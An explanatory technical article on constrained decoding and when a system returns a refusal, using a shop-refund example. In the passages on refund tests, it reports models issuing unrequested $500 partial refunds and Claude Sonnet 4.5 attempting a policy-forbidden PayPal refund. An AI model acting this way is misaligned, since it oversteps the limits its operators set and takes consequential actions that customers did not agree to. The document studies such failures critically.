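# Refusal as an Output When Constrained Generation Has No Permitted Answer

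## How constrained generation works and how it runs out of permitted answers

Constrained decoding makes a language model's output obey a stated rule. Before the model emits each token (a word or a piece of a word), a program removes every token that would break the rule. Developers use the method to get output that other software can read and act on, such as a database query, a tool call with arguments of the right type, or an object in JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs. The method enforces the rule well, but it does not ensure that any output the rule permits will answer the request. When none does, an ordinary decoder still emits something, runs until it hits a length limit, or crashes. It could instead return a refusal, an explicit, machine-readable output stating that the system will not carry out the request. The research literature often calls this abstention.

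### One token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The decoder, the program that runs the model, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get new probabilities. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches its length limit.

Constrained decoding adds a completion engine to this loop. At each step, the engine tries each token in the vocabulary as a continuation of the text so far and returns a token mask, which is a list with a one or a zero for each token (*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, 2026). A zero sets that token's probability to zero. The engine is supposed to look ahead when it tests a token. Under the definition in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025), a token gets a one only if the output would still have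 a permitted completion, meaning a way to finish it that satisfies the constraint.

The surviving probabilities no longer add up to one, so the decoder renormalises them, dividing each by their sum. Write $p(v \mid x)$ for the model's probability of token $v$ after text $x$, and $A(x)$ for the set of tokens that the mask leaves. The decoder then samples from

$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{w \in A(x)} p(w \mid x)} \ \text{ if } v \in A(x), \qquad q(v \mid x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

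Suppose a form asks for the capital of Australia and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The model gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.07, Melbourne 0.02 and Perth 0.01, but the form accepts only Melbourne or Perth. Masking the other two tokens removes 0.97 of the probability, and dividing by the remaining 0.03 gives Melbourne 0.67 and Perth 0.33. If the form accepts only Perth, Perth's probability rises from 0.01 to 1. This calculation works as long as at least one permitted token has positive probability. If none does, the sum is zero and the decoder has nothing to sample. Before proving anything about the method, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) assume in *Constrained Decoding* that this never happens.

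An instruction in a prompt ("answer only with a city from the list") changes the probabilities of possible continuations, whereas a mask removes some of them. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the mask's guarantee covers only what the decoder can emit, not whether the output ends or has the right meaning.

### Where the removed probability goes

The effect can be stranger over several steps than in the one-step city example, because an ordinary decoder never revises a token it has already emitted. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) describes a case from code completion in which a programmer using version 2.0 of the machine-learning library PyTorch needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most probable completion, at 57.44%, is `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists under that name. The second, at 19.21%, is `linalg.matrix_rank`, which exists and is correct. `matrix_power`,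 which exists but computes something else, is far down the list at 0.20%.

Now the decoder applies a mask of existing function names. The model gives `matrix` a 60.46% probability as the first token, and the mask allows it because several real functions begin that way. After the underscore that follows, the model gives `rank` a 99.59% probability, but the mask removes it. The decoder must then choose among continuations that together held less than half a percent, and it usually picks `power`. The mask raises the overall probability of `matrix_power` from 0.20% to 57.70%.

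The probability of the correct function rose only slightly, from 19.21% to 20.12%, which helps resolve an apparent disagreement in the literature about whether masking reduces accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer if that answer is permitted and the prompt, reasoning and expected format stay the same, because each renormalisation divides by a number no greater than one. In their tests on eleven open models, the accuracy losses that earlier studies had blamed on masking came largely from mismatched prompts and formats. The PyTorch case is consistent with these findings. But the theorem does not cover which wrong answers gain the freed probability, and here nearly all of it went to one that had almost no probability before masking.

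To fix this, Li and colleagues let the decoder go back and replace earlier tokens. They tested the method on function names from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, in a version where the old names had a longer prefix. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small code model, produced exactly the right name in 7.16% of cases without a mask, 18.38% with one and 54.89% with backtracking. The gap between masking and backtracking may well differ in larger models.

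Alpay and Senturk (2026) give the general condition in *Attention Meets Reachability*. Masking produces the same distribution as sampling freely and keeping only the permitted outputs if, at each step, every permitted next token has the same chance of leading to a permitted finish. In their small example, the permitted outputs are "a" and "ba", and the model opens with "b" 40% of the time but then almost never continues with "a". Under masking, 40% of outputs start with "b", compared with about 6% when sampling freely and discarding the failures.

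The feasible mass is the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens before the decoder applied the mask. It is the denominator in the formula above. In the city example it is 0.03, and at the step where PyTorch's `rank` disappeared it is at most 0.0041. *Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the distortion at each step equals the logarithm of one over the feasible mass. The paper measures distortion by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution lies from another. The distortion is zero when the feasible mass is 1, about 3.5 in the city example and at least about 5.5 in the `rank` example, and it adds up over the steps of the output.

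Feasible mass can be low even when the right answer is permitted. Reddy and colleagues describe a model that would naturally begin "The answer is 14" but has to open with a curly brace. Feasible mass is close to zero for the first few tokens, even though the object can contain 14. They have the model write a free draft first, then generate the constrained version with the draft in view, which makes the braces and quotation marks much more likely. Under a strict JSON format, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 15.24% to 39.0%. A draft would not help with the city form, because Canberra is not on its list.

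### Rules about form and rules about action

The curly brace comes from a format constraint, a rule about how an answer must be written, while the list of cities is a policy constraint, a rule about which answers or actions the system allows. Nguyen and colleagues' key assumption is that the right answer is permitted. They note that this usually holds when the rule fixes only the format and the answer field can take any value. It can fail when the rule excludes the correct answer because of its meaning, and then accuracy is zero however capable the model is. The dispute over whether masking harms reasoning therefore has little bearing on refusal, which matters most when the right answer is already excluded.

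A rule that limits the content of an answer is a policy constraint regardless of which file contains it. A JSON schema is the usual way to declare which fields an object must have, but it can also list the permitted values of a field. A schema that accepts only Melbourne or Perth is therefore a policy constraint, even if its developer thought of it as formatting.

Commercial systems often use policies to constrain actions. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example policy for a refund tool lets only the user John process refunds, and only for less than 500 dollars. (The description says "$500 or less", but the code, which determines what is allowed, excludes exactly 500.) An output can satisfy the format and still break the policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer of a simulated shop who wants a refund sent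 to a PayPal account instead of the credit card that paid for the order. The tool call can be valid JSON, but the shop's policy forbids it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it anyway, even though its instructions included the policy. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks format and policy separately. It uses a grammar and a type check to enforce the call's form, then a logical solver to test the call against the policy before the call runs.

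### A refund the assistant cannot give

A support assistant for an online shop might have to output one JSON object that names an action and its arguments. The policy allows three actions: look up an order, send the customer a status message, or refund up to 50 dollars. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a 400-dollar refund. The assistant's output depends on the exact rules and on how well the mask looks ahead.

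The rules may permit no output from the start. Suppose another rule requires the assistant to refund the full sum in every refund request. The amount must then be both 400 and no more than 50, which no object can satisfy, so a mask with perfect lookahead permits no first token. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running language models, raises an exception when the function that lists the permitted tokens returns an empty set, a change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Fix*.

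Without the extra rule, the mask checks only that the amount is a number, and applies the 50-dollar cap when the model tries to finish it. Suppose the model writes 4, 0, 0. It cannot stop there, because 400 is over the cap, and more digits cannot lower the number. The assistant has reached a dead end, a partial output with no permitted completion. The mask still allows digits, so the decoder adds them until it reaches the length limit. *ChopChop* (2025) calls a checker sound if every partial output it accepts can still become a permitted one, which is not true of this mask.

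Even with a sound checker, the decoder can get stuck when length is limited, because a valid beginning may need more tokens to complete than remain. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) also raises this problem. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues show a tool call in which the model keeps opening new braces inside an extra field. Each brace is valid, but the object is never finished. In their tests on JSON tool calls, ordinary masking satisfied the constraint about 95% of the time, while a mask that accounted for the remaining token budget satisfied it every time.

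Suppose the developer repairs the mask so that it looks ahead properly. The model, writing one digit at a time, produces 4 and then 0. A third digit would break the cap, so the mask removes that option, and the amount can only end there or continue with a decimal point. The model then closes the object, and a customer who asked for 400 dollars receives 40, a sum that nobody requested or decided on. With a vocabulary in which 400 is a single token, the decoder might instead produce 50, or a status message saying that a parcel has already arrived. These outputs are substitute answers, which satisfy every constraint but either do not do what the customer asked or assert something the system does not know.

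Models have issued substitute refunds in tests. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own company's product with simulated tools. Six models were asked for an immediate $1,200 refund when each call was capped at $500. The correct response was to refund nothing and escalate. The cap held in all 60 trials, but in nine the model issued a $500 refund that the customer had not agreed to (seven by Qwen 3.5 122B and two by Ministral 3 14B).

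The cap in those trials checked finished calls rather than masking tokens, and it blocked only one over-limit attempt, so the models apparently settled on 500 without being forced to. In a comparison setup without an enforced cap, six of 60 trials ended with the same partial refund, four of them with Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model. The same substitution can happen with facts. *PhantomFill* (2026) reports that a model with no evidence to go on filled a required sentiment field in all 40 trials.

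Substitute answers are the easiest of these failures to miss because they pass every automatic check. An empty mask raises an exception, and a dead end typically leaves a truncated object that the next program cannot read. The 40-dollar refund parses, respects the cap, goes through and is logged as completed. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, likewise treats "wrong answer, valid schema" as a more serious concern than broken JSON. Feasible mass would give some warning at the third digit if the model had put most of its probability on another zero, but none if the model itself favored a permitted amount, because the mask would then remove almost nothing.

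A refusal reports a decision about the request, and the receiving program can act on it by telling the customer or passing the case to a person. An exception is different, even when the rules have left no permitted answer, because a runtime error indicates a failure of the decoder, solver, server or network and carries no information about what the model decided. Retrying may fix a timeout, but it will not bring a value of 400 under a limit of 50. Unless the developer catches the exception from an empty mask and translates it into a refusal, the calling program will treat it as another crash. Agent-C does part of this translation. If it finds no compliant tool call within a set number of attempts, it emits a call named `emit_error` that lists possible reasons, and the model receives that message at its next step. The message establishes only that the search stopped without finding a compliant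 call, and one may still exist.

The mask also applies to refusals. A model asked for the 400 dollars in ordinary conversation might put most of its probability on a sentence such as "I can't refund that amount". In the shop's system that sentence is not one of the three permitted actions, so the mask removes it, and renormalisation moves its probability to the look-up, the status message and the small refund. The decoder can emit a refusal only if the developer has added one to the permitted outputs, either as a value in the schema or through the separate field that some commercial interfaces provide.

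## Deciding when to refuse and when to do something else

A system that can refuse needs a rule for when to do so. It must first discard every output that breaks a hard policy constraint, however useful that output would be. If any outputs remain, it then checks whether the best one serves the request well enough to justify the risk of being wrong.

### The constraint comes first

A filter excludes violations without relying on an estimate of their probability. If a violation were instead treated as a very large penalty on the same scale as everything else, the penalty would have to be multiplied by a probability, which comes from the model or some other fallible estimate. A bad enough estimate, or a customer with a persuasive enough story, would then let the violation through. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a robot controller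 that uses a filter. A learned model scores candidate movements for risk and progress, but a fixed check against the robot's geometry and physical limits decides which are admissible, so a bad score can reorder the admissible movements but cannot add to them.

Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave uses the same order. A short list of hard constraints, such as never giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, first filters the possible actions, and the model then weighs most other considerations case by case. Anthropic notes that refusing is always compatible with these constraints, because each one restricts what the model does and none sets a goal it must achieve. If a shop writes its rules as prohibitions, its assistant can also refuse without breaking any of them. The empty mask in the refund example came from a rule that required an action, refunding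 the full sum.

A filter is still only as reliable as the check behind it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) contrasts a daily cap on transfers, which a program can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, which depends on a fallible judge to recognise personal data. Enforcing the ban more strictly catches more harmful emails but also blocks more harmless ones. Without more information, no rule can improve this trade-off beyond a certain point. The shop's 50-dollar cap is as easy to check as the transfer cap, so it can be a true filter.

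### How sure the system has to be

Suppose that some permitted answers remain and that the best of them has probability $p$ of being right. A right answer brings benefit $b$, a wrong one does harm $h$, and refusing costs $r$, perhaps because the customer then has to telephone. On average, answering is worth $pb - (1-p)h$ and refusing is worth $-r$. Answering is better when

$$pb - (1-p)h > -r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{h-r}{b+h}.$$

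With $b = 1$, $h = 9$ and $r = 0$, the system should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. If the penalty for refusing rises to 1, the threshold falls to 80%. When refusing is as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero, so the system should give even a poor guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes marking language model tests with $r = 0$. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9, as in the first example. Most tests don't penalize wrong answers ($h = 0$), so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

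The threshold is a version of a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers with a reject option, which are programs that sort inputs into classes and may decline to sort some of them. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule, a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. The classifier should reject an input if its highest class probability is at most $1 - c$. Putting $b = 0$, $h = 1$ and $r = c$ into the formula above gives the same threshold. In the other direction, any choice of $b$, $h$ and $r$ corresponds to

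$$c = \frac{b+r}{b+h},$$

which is the loss from refusing when a right answer was available, divided by the loss from answering wrongly. For the second example this is 2/10, or 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) happens to use the same figure to show that the rule needs less information than it seems to. A classifier that knows its probability is above 0.8 can go ahead, and it makes no difference whether the exact value is 0.88 or 0.96.

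But the estimate has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. Constrained decoding can produce a very poor estimate. In the form that accepted only Perth as the capital of Australia, masking raised Perth's probability to 1, which would pass any threshold below 1. So $p$ should come from before the mask or from a separate check. Even the unmasked probability is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right, because it measures how likely the model is to write that answer.

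Fumera and colleagues suggested using several thresholds tied to the different classes, which suits a system that takes actions. Looking up the wrong order does little harm, so with $b = 1$, $h = 1$ and $r = 0$ a probability above 0.50 is enough. A payment to the wrong account might warrant $h = 99$, which raises the threshold to 0.99. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls penalties based on real harms impractical for general tests, because harms vary with the application and its users. That objection is weaker for a shop, which has one application and probably a fair idea of what a mistaken refund costs. In the case of the 400-dollar refund, no permitted action does what the customer asked, so $p$ is close to zero and the assistant should refuse for any plausible values of $b$, $h$ and $r$.

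### Other things the system could do

Refusing and answering are rarely the only options. The assistant could also ask a clarifying question, do part of what the customer wants, propose a changed request, take a harmless default action, or pass the case to a person. The same calculation applies to each option, using its own drawbacks and chance of success.

Take the clarifying question. Let $q$ be the cost of asking and $s$ the chance that the reply leads to a permitted answer that is certain to be right. If the reply does not help, the assistant refuses. Asking is then worth $sb - (1-s)r - q$, which beats refusing outright when

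$$s > \frac{q}{b+r}.$$

With $b = 1$, $r = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, a chance of more than one in ten is enough to justify asking. Asking is therefore often worthwhile when a request is ambiguous, for instance when the customer has bought two coffee machines and mentions only one. But no reply can raise the 50-dollar cap, so a question about the 400-dollar refund would only delay the refusal.

The assistant might instead ask whether the customer would accept 50 dollars. This is a corrected request, which differs from a substitute answer in that the customer consents to it. The partial refunds that models issued in Stettler and colleagues' trials would have been acceptable if the simulated customer had agreed to them first.

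A default action, such as logging the complaint, is safe and may be useful, but the assistant still has to tell the customer that no refund is coming. Passing the case to a person can achieve more, because a manager may have authority to refund 400 dollars, but it also takes staff time and makes the customer wait. Ray cautions that human review preserves a system's formal guarantee only if the reviewer never approves a violation.

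### Halting and editing

Computer security researchers studied what such interventions can guarantee long before anyone applied them to language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a policy. Schneider modelled them as security automata, state machines that read each step in turn and reject any step for which the policy provides no transition. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

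In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has already paid a seller. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller that stops has done nothing forbidden. Halting also cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone waits for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops. In the shop, halting can guarantee that no refund exceeds 50 dollars, but not that customers receive the refunds they are owed or hear back within a day.

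In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave the monitor more powers. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. For example, a monitor might drop an unauthenticated login and wait to see whether an authenticated one follows. In another example, a passenger boards a San Francisco cable car without showing a ticket, and the monitor inserts the missing step.

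Ligatti and his co-authors set two conditions for good enforcement. Soundness requires every output to obey the policy. Transparency requires the monitor to preserve the meaning of any sequence that already obeyed the policy. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked everything would count as enforcing any policy.

When a monitor replaces a forbidden sequence, soundness requires the replacement to obey the policy. Transparency requires the monitor to leave the model's choices alone when all of them are permitted. Neither condition requires the replacement to do what anyone asked for. A token mask with perfect lookahead meets both conditions even if it turns a forbidden 400 into 40. A developer who wants to prevent this needs a further condition, for example that any edited output must be either something the customer has accepted or a refusal.

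Editing is also weaker when actions are irreversible. An edit automaton can ensure that a confirmation follows every payment by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. Ray proves that a gate on an AI agent's tool calls cannot do this if it must decide on each call as it comes, because it cannot take back a payment that has gone through. Ray also finds that such a gate can enforce no more policies by substituting actions than by blocking them, although substitution can make the results more useful. The reason to offer an alternative to refusal is therefore to help the customer.

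### When the system has to keep acting

A moving robot or train cannot simply produce no output. Engineers protect such machines with shields, which are monitors that override an unsafe action with a fallback. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate during the next control cycle only if

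$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

where $x$ is the train's position, $v$ its speed, $T$ the maximum length of the cycle, and $A$ and $B$ the rates of acceleration and braking. The first three terms give the train's position after a full cycle of acceleration, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a one-second cycle and both rates at one metre per second squared, the train may accelerate only if it has at least 241 metres of track left. It needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes immediately.

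Braking is a safe fallback here only because the train starts with enough room to stop and the shield never lets it use up that room. A decoder likewise has to keep a refusal possible at every step. If it has already written 400 in the amount field under a cap of 50, neither a permitted answer nor a refusal can follow those digits.

Zhong and colleagues propose four responses for a robot to try in order, until one succeeds, when it has no admissible movement. The first is a safe stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot should operate. The second is to back up to the last state that had an admissible movement. The third is to replan by generating more candidates over a shorter horizon, and the fourth is to ask a person to take remote control. Since the stop should always succeed, the other three presumably describe what the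 robot does once it is standing still. Zhong and colleagues also want developers to report how often the robot reaches each response, because a robot that is safe only by constantly stopping is of little use.

For the shop's assistant, stopping means running no tool call. Recovering means returning to the last partial output that still had a permitted completion, as the backtracking decoder did with PyTorch function names. Replanning means asking the model for a different call, ideally with the reason for the block in its prompt, and escalating means handing the case to staff. Recovery and replanning can help if a permitted answer exists and the model made a wrong choice before reaching it. If the cap itself rules out what the customer wants, they only give the model more chances to produce a substitute, so the assistant should stop and then either refuse or escalate.

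The ladder depends on a safe stop being available. Zhong and colleagues assume that the robot's model of itself and its surroundings is accurate enough, and they exclude hazards such as unexpected loads and sensor blind spots. Other shields handle cases where no action is safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software in which the shield permits the least risky actions if every action exceeds the risk limit. Relaxing the constraint in this way is sensible for a machine that must do something, but an assistant that can refuse does not have that justification.

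Software can usually stop safely, but stopping is less safe halfway through a job. If the assistant cancels an order and then finds that it cannot issue the refund, the customer is left without the machine or the money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that blocking individual unsafe actions does not ensure that the whole task ends safely. Blocking an action early can also help a task succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports cases in which blocking a forbidden action raised the success rate, because the action would have silently corrupted records beyond repair. Both findings are reasons to check the whole request before the first irreversible step.

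### Whether a partial answer is better than a refusal

Much recent safety research argues that outright refusal is crude and that a model should give as much help as it safely can. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion limited to general, non-operational guidance, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1.

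An answer with a severe violation scores zero for safety, so it gets no reward, as it would under a filter. But because the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, extra helpfulness can still make up for a small loss of safety. An answer that scores 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.8, while a perfectly safe answer that is half as helpful gets 0.5. The training only changes what the model tends to write, so a system with hard constraints would still need a separate check.

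OpenAI compared a safe-completion model with a model trained to refuse. The two differed only in their safety training, and human reviewers judged their answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%.

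It is less clear whether partial answers caused the improvement. In automated grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and concrete alternatives can score 3, so a model could gain a point or two just by refusing more informatively. Yuan and colleagues also have the model refuse requests it cannot safely meet even in part, and users who state a clear intention to do harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly leaves unchanged which requests a model refuses, but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

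*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested partial answers more directly by giving 20 models requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. One of the 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded all the responses. Answers that stayed on the topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58.14% of the time, compared with 52.06% for direct answers. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task, and then did that task concretely, were unsafe only 18.65% of the time. These results suggest that vagueness is poor protection, but they don't prove that it makes an answer more dangerous, because the models may have kept to generalities mainly on the riskier requests. The comparison leaves out outright refusals, which were too rare to include.

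All of these experiments used free text, in which a model can explain what it has left out. A fixed format may have no room for that explanation. An action with an amount of 40 doesn't show that the 40 is only part of 400, and yes-or-no fields and labels from a fixed list have the same problem. A partial answer in such a format is therefore a substitute answer, and the system should refuse unless the customer has agreed to the smaller sum.

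Partial answers become possible again when the format allows a separate result for each part of a request. If a customer wants refunds on three items and only two are under the cap, the assistant can grant those two and refuse the third, but only if it knows the customer will accept a partial refund.

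## Detecting that no permitted completion exists

A system must establish that the rules permit no answer before it can refuse for that reason. A check on a partial output may find a permitted completion, prove that none exists, or stop before doing either. Many decoders drop the candidate token in both of the last two cases, although only a proof shows that the rules are the obstacle. Such proofs take little computation for simple formats, but they become slow, and sometimes impossible to obtain, when the rules depend on what an output means.

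### Distance to the nearest valid ending

The check that takes the least computation works for rules that a finite automaton can express. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the output piece by piece and changes state with each piece. Some states are accepting, meaning the output may end there. An automaton can express rules such as a form with fixed fields, a list of allowed values, or a limit of 50 dollars on an amount.

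Every state has a distance, the smallest number of further tokens that leads to an accepting state. Write $c_t$ for the state that follows state $c$ after token $t$. Then

$$\text{need}(c) = 0 \ \text{ if } c \text{ is accepting}, \qquad \text{need}(c) = \min_t \,\bigl(1 + \text{need}(c_t)\bigr) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If no route leads from a state to an accepting state, its distance is infinite and it is a dead end. A standard shortest-path algorithm can compute the distances for all states before the model runs.

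*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) uses these distances to build a token mask that respects the length limit. With $r$ tokens left, this budget mask permits token $t$ only if $1 + \text{need}(c_t) \le r$. The full version also counts any text that the format forces after $t$. Asadulaev proves that if the distance from the start is within the limit, every output under the mask is valid, regardless of the model or sampling method. Any less restrictive mask would lose this guarantee, because the budget mask already permits every token from which a valid ending still fits.

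Suppose the shortest permitted output takes 12 tokens and the limit is 10. The distance from the start is 12, so the decoder can report, before running the model, that no permitted output fits. With a limit of 14, generation can begin. After five tokens along the shortest route, nine tokens remain in the budget and the distance is seven. If the next token would open an optional field and raise the distance to nine, the budget mask removes it, because that token and the nine needed after it would total ten.

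If the distance is 12 and the limit is 10, the developer should raise the limit, but if the distance is infinite, no limit would help. The shop's contradictory rules about the 400-dollar refund make the distance infinite. One automaton accepts only a refund of exactly 400 dollars and another accepts only refunds of up to 50 dollars, so an automaton that combines them cannot reach an accepting state.

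The shop's ordinary policy always permits some output, because the assistant can always send a status message. To find out whether any permitted output does what the customer asked, the developer has to add the request to the rules as a temporary constraint ("refund exactly 400") and test whether any output satisfies both the rules and the request. A proof that none does is only as reliable as the program that read the amount from the customer's message.

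Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, do something similar for household robots. Their automata encode the task's goal and each action's preconditions, for example that the dishwasher must be open before a plate goes in. Combining automata can take a lot of memory, because the numbers of states multiply. For a typical task, a single automaton for the output format and the state of the room would have had more than 350 million states and needed 107 terabytes of memory. Checking the format token by token and the plan action by action reduced the memory needed to under 2 gigabytes.

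If Meta-Ctrl proves that a task can't be completed under its rules within the 40 actions it looks ahead, it drops the goal and the preconditions and enforces only the format. The robot then receives a well-formed plan for a task the system has just shown to be infeasible within that limit. A system with a refusal option should refuse instead.

The budget mask can also hide a problem. In Asadulaev's tests with Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, 90 of 90 JSON outputs were valid under tight token limits with the mask, compared with 3 of 90 without it. In one test, which asked for a description of an event, the output listed three attendees with a limit of 320 tokens and one with a limit of 48. With a limit of 32, it left the venue and city blank and gave an empty list of attendees. That output is valid, but it is a substitute answer, since a program reading it would treat the event as having no attendees.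 The mask guarantees that some permitted output can still be completed within the token limit, and a developer who wants that output to be a refusal has to compute the distance to the nearest refusal separately.

### Nested formats

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth. A context-free grammar can, because its rules replace a symbol with a sequence of symbols, which allows an object to contain an object that contains another.

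*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) presents a test for whether a partial output has a valid completion. The test is designed for diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. In the partial C++ program `int □() { □ 2; }`, each square is a blank, and one valid completion is `int main() {return 2;}`. A finite automaton can describe every text that filling the blanks could produce, valid or not. The method intersects that set with the set of texts that the grammar permits. A valid completion exists if and only if the intersection is non-empty. Ordinary left-to-right decoding is the special case with a single blank at the end.

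To test for emptiness, the algorithm first marks the symbols that can produce finished text directly. It then repeatedly marks any symbol that has a rule made up entirely of marked parts. A completion exists if the algorithm eventually marks the start symbol, and none exists if it runs out of symbols it can mark before then. Suppose that in the shop's schema a refund consists of an amount and an approval, and an approval consists of a signature and another approval. The algorithm marks the amount and the signature, but it can mark an approval only if it has already marked one, so it never marks the refund, which means no refund object can be finished.

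The combined grammar can grow with the cube of the number of automaton states, so Mündler and his co-authors generate only the parts that the search needs. With this, generation took less than twice as long on average for models of about seven billion parameters. Because their test lets each blank be any length, an empty intersection proves that no completion exists under any token limit, but a non-empty one does not show that a completion fits within a particular limit.

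The same search can supply a valid completion, and the decoder inserts one at random after rejecting 100 of the model's proposals in a row. Mündler and colleagues found that this is rare, as only 0.7% of valid completions were missing from the model's first 50 proposals. Inserting a random valid completion keeps the syntax correct. In a system that takes actions, though, 100 rejections in a row probably mean that the rules exclude what the model would otherwise write, and a random permitted action is a poor replacement.

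*Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) describes a test for the same kind of model that takes less computation. The decoder samples several ways of filling the blanks and accepts a token if any of them passes the parser. A single pass proves that the output can continue. After a set number of failures, the decoder rejects the token, although a filling it didn't sample might have passed.

Adding a token limit to a context-free grammar also makes a negative result less conclusive. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) estimates in advance how many tokens each situation needs to reach a valid ending. It computes these estimates only up to a fixed nesting depth, since nesting can continue indefinitely. If the estimate at the start is within the limit, the decoder always returns a valid output. But the estimates are upper bounds, because the method counts tokens for each grammar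 symbol separately, whereas one token may cover both a closing quotation mark and a closing brace. A valid output may also need deeper nesting than the method examined. An estimate of 12 tokens against a limit of 10 is therefore a good reason to raise the limit and try again, but it doesn't prove that no valid output fits within 10.

### Asking a solver

Other rules depend on what the output means. In the programming language C, a division is safe only if the divisor cannot be zero, which depends on the lines before it. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks such rules with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas or proves that there are none. For each token the model proposes, AGDecode builds a syntax tree of the program so far, with placeholders for the unwritten parts. It translates the tree and the safety rules into formulas, and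 the solver checks whether any way of filling the placeholders yields a safe program.

Suppose the model has written a function that takes a number `num`, allocates memory at an address `x`, and then runs `*x = 16 / num;`. The allocation may have failed, and `num` may be zero. Nothing the model writes afterwards can make this line safe, so no permitted completion exists, even though the code so far is valid C syntax.

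Maghera and colleagues prove that if the solver finds the formulas unsatisfiable, no program with this beginning obeys the rules. They also prove that the beginning of a valid program always passes, assuming the solver always reaches an answer. Real solvers do not always reach one. In experiments with CodeLlama-13B, an older code model, on 77 programming tasks at three levels of sampling randomness, between 21.7% and 25.4% of the solver queries exceeded the five-second limit.

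When the solver reached an answer, it took a median of one or two milliseconds to prove a token impossible and between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds to show that one was safe. This is encouraging for refusal, which depends on proofs of impossibility, although some of the timeouts may have been impossible cases that were hard to prove. Most timeouts came in the middle of an expression. After `arr[i`, the `i` could be a complete variable, the start of `i + 1` or the start of a longer name, and the solver has to consider them all. Once the statement is finished, there is only one expression to check. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking at the end of each statement may be practical where checking every token is not.

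AGDecode has two ways of handling a timeout. In conservative mode, it rejects the token, so no unsafe program gets through. But it may reject valid tokens, and if it rejects enough of them, it reaches a dead end caused by the timeouts rather than the rules. In speculative mode, it accepts the token and relies on a later query to check the whole program up to that point. That query may find that the program became unsafe many tokens ago. If the output ends before any later query succeeds, the last part is unverified.

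Maghera and colleagues ran their experiments in speculative mode and call their lack of backtracking a severe limitation. When a query fails after a run of unverified tokens, any of those tokens could be the cause, and going back one token may not be enough. If the model wrote `arr[0]` without first checking the array's address, the decoder could drop the index and turn the expression into a check. If the model wrote `*arr`, dropping the name left an asterisk that still needed a safe address after it, and nearly all of these programs could not be recovered.

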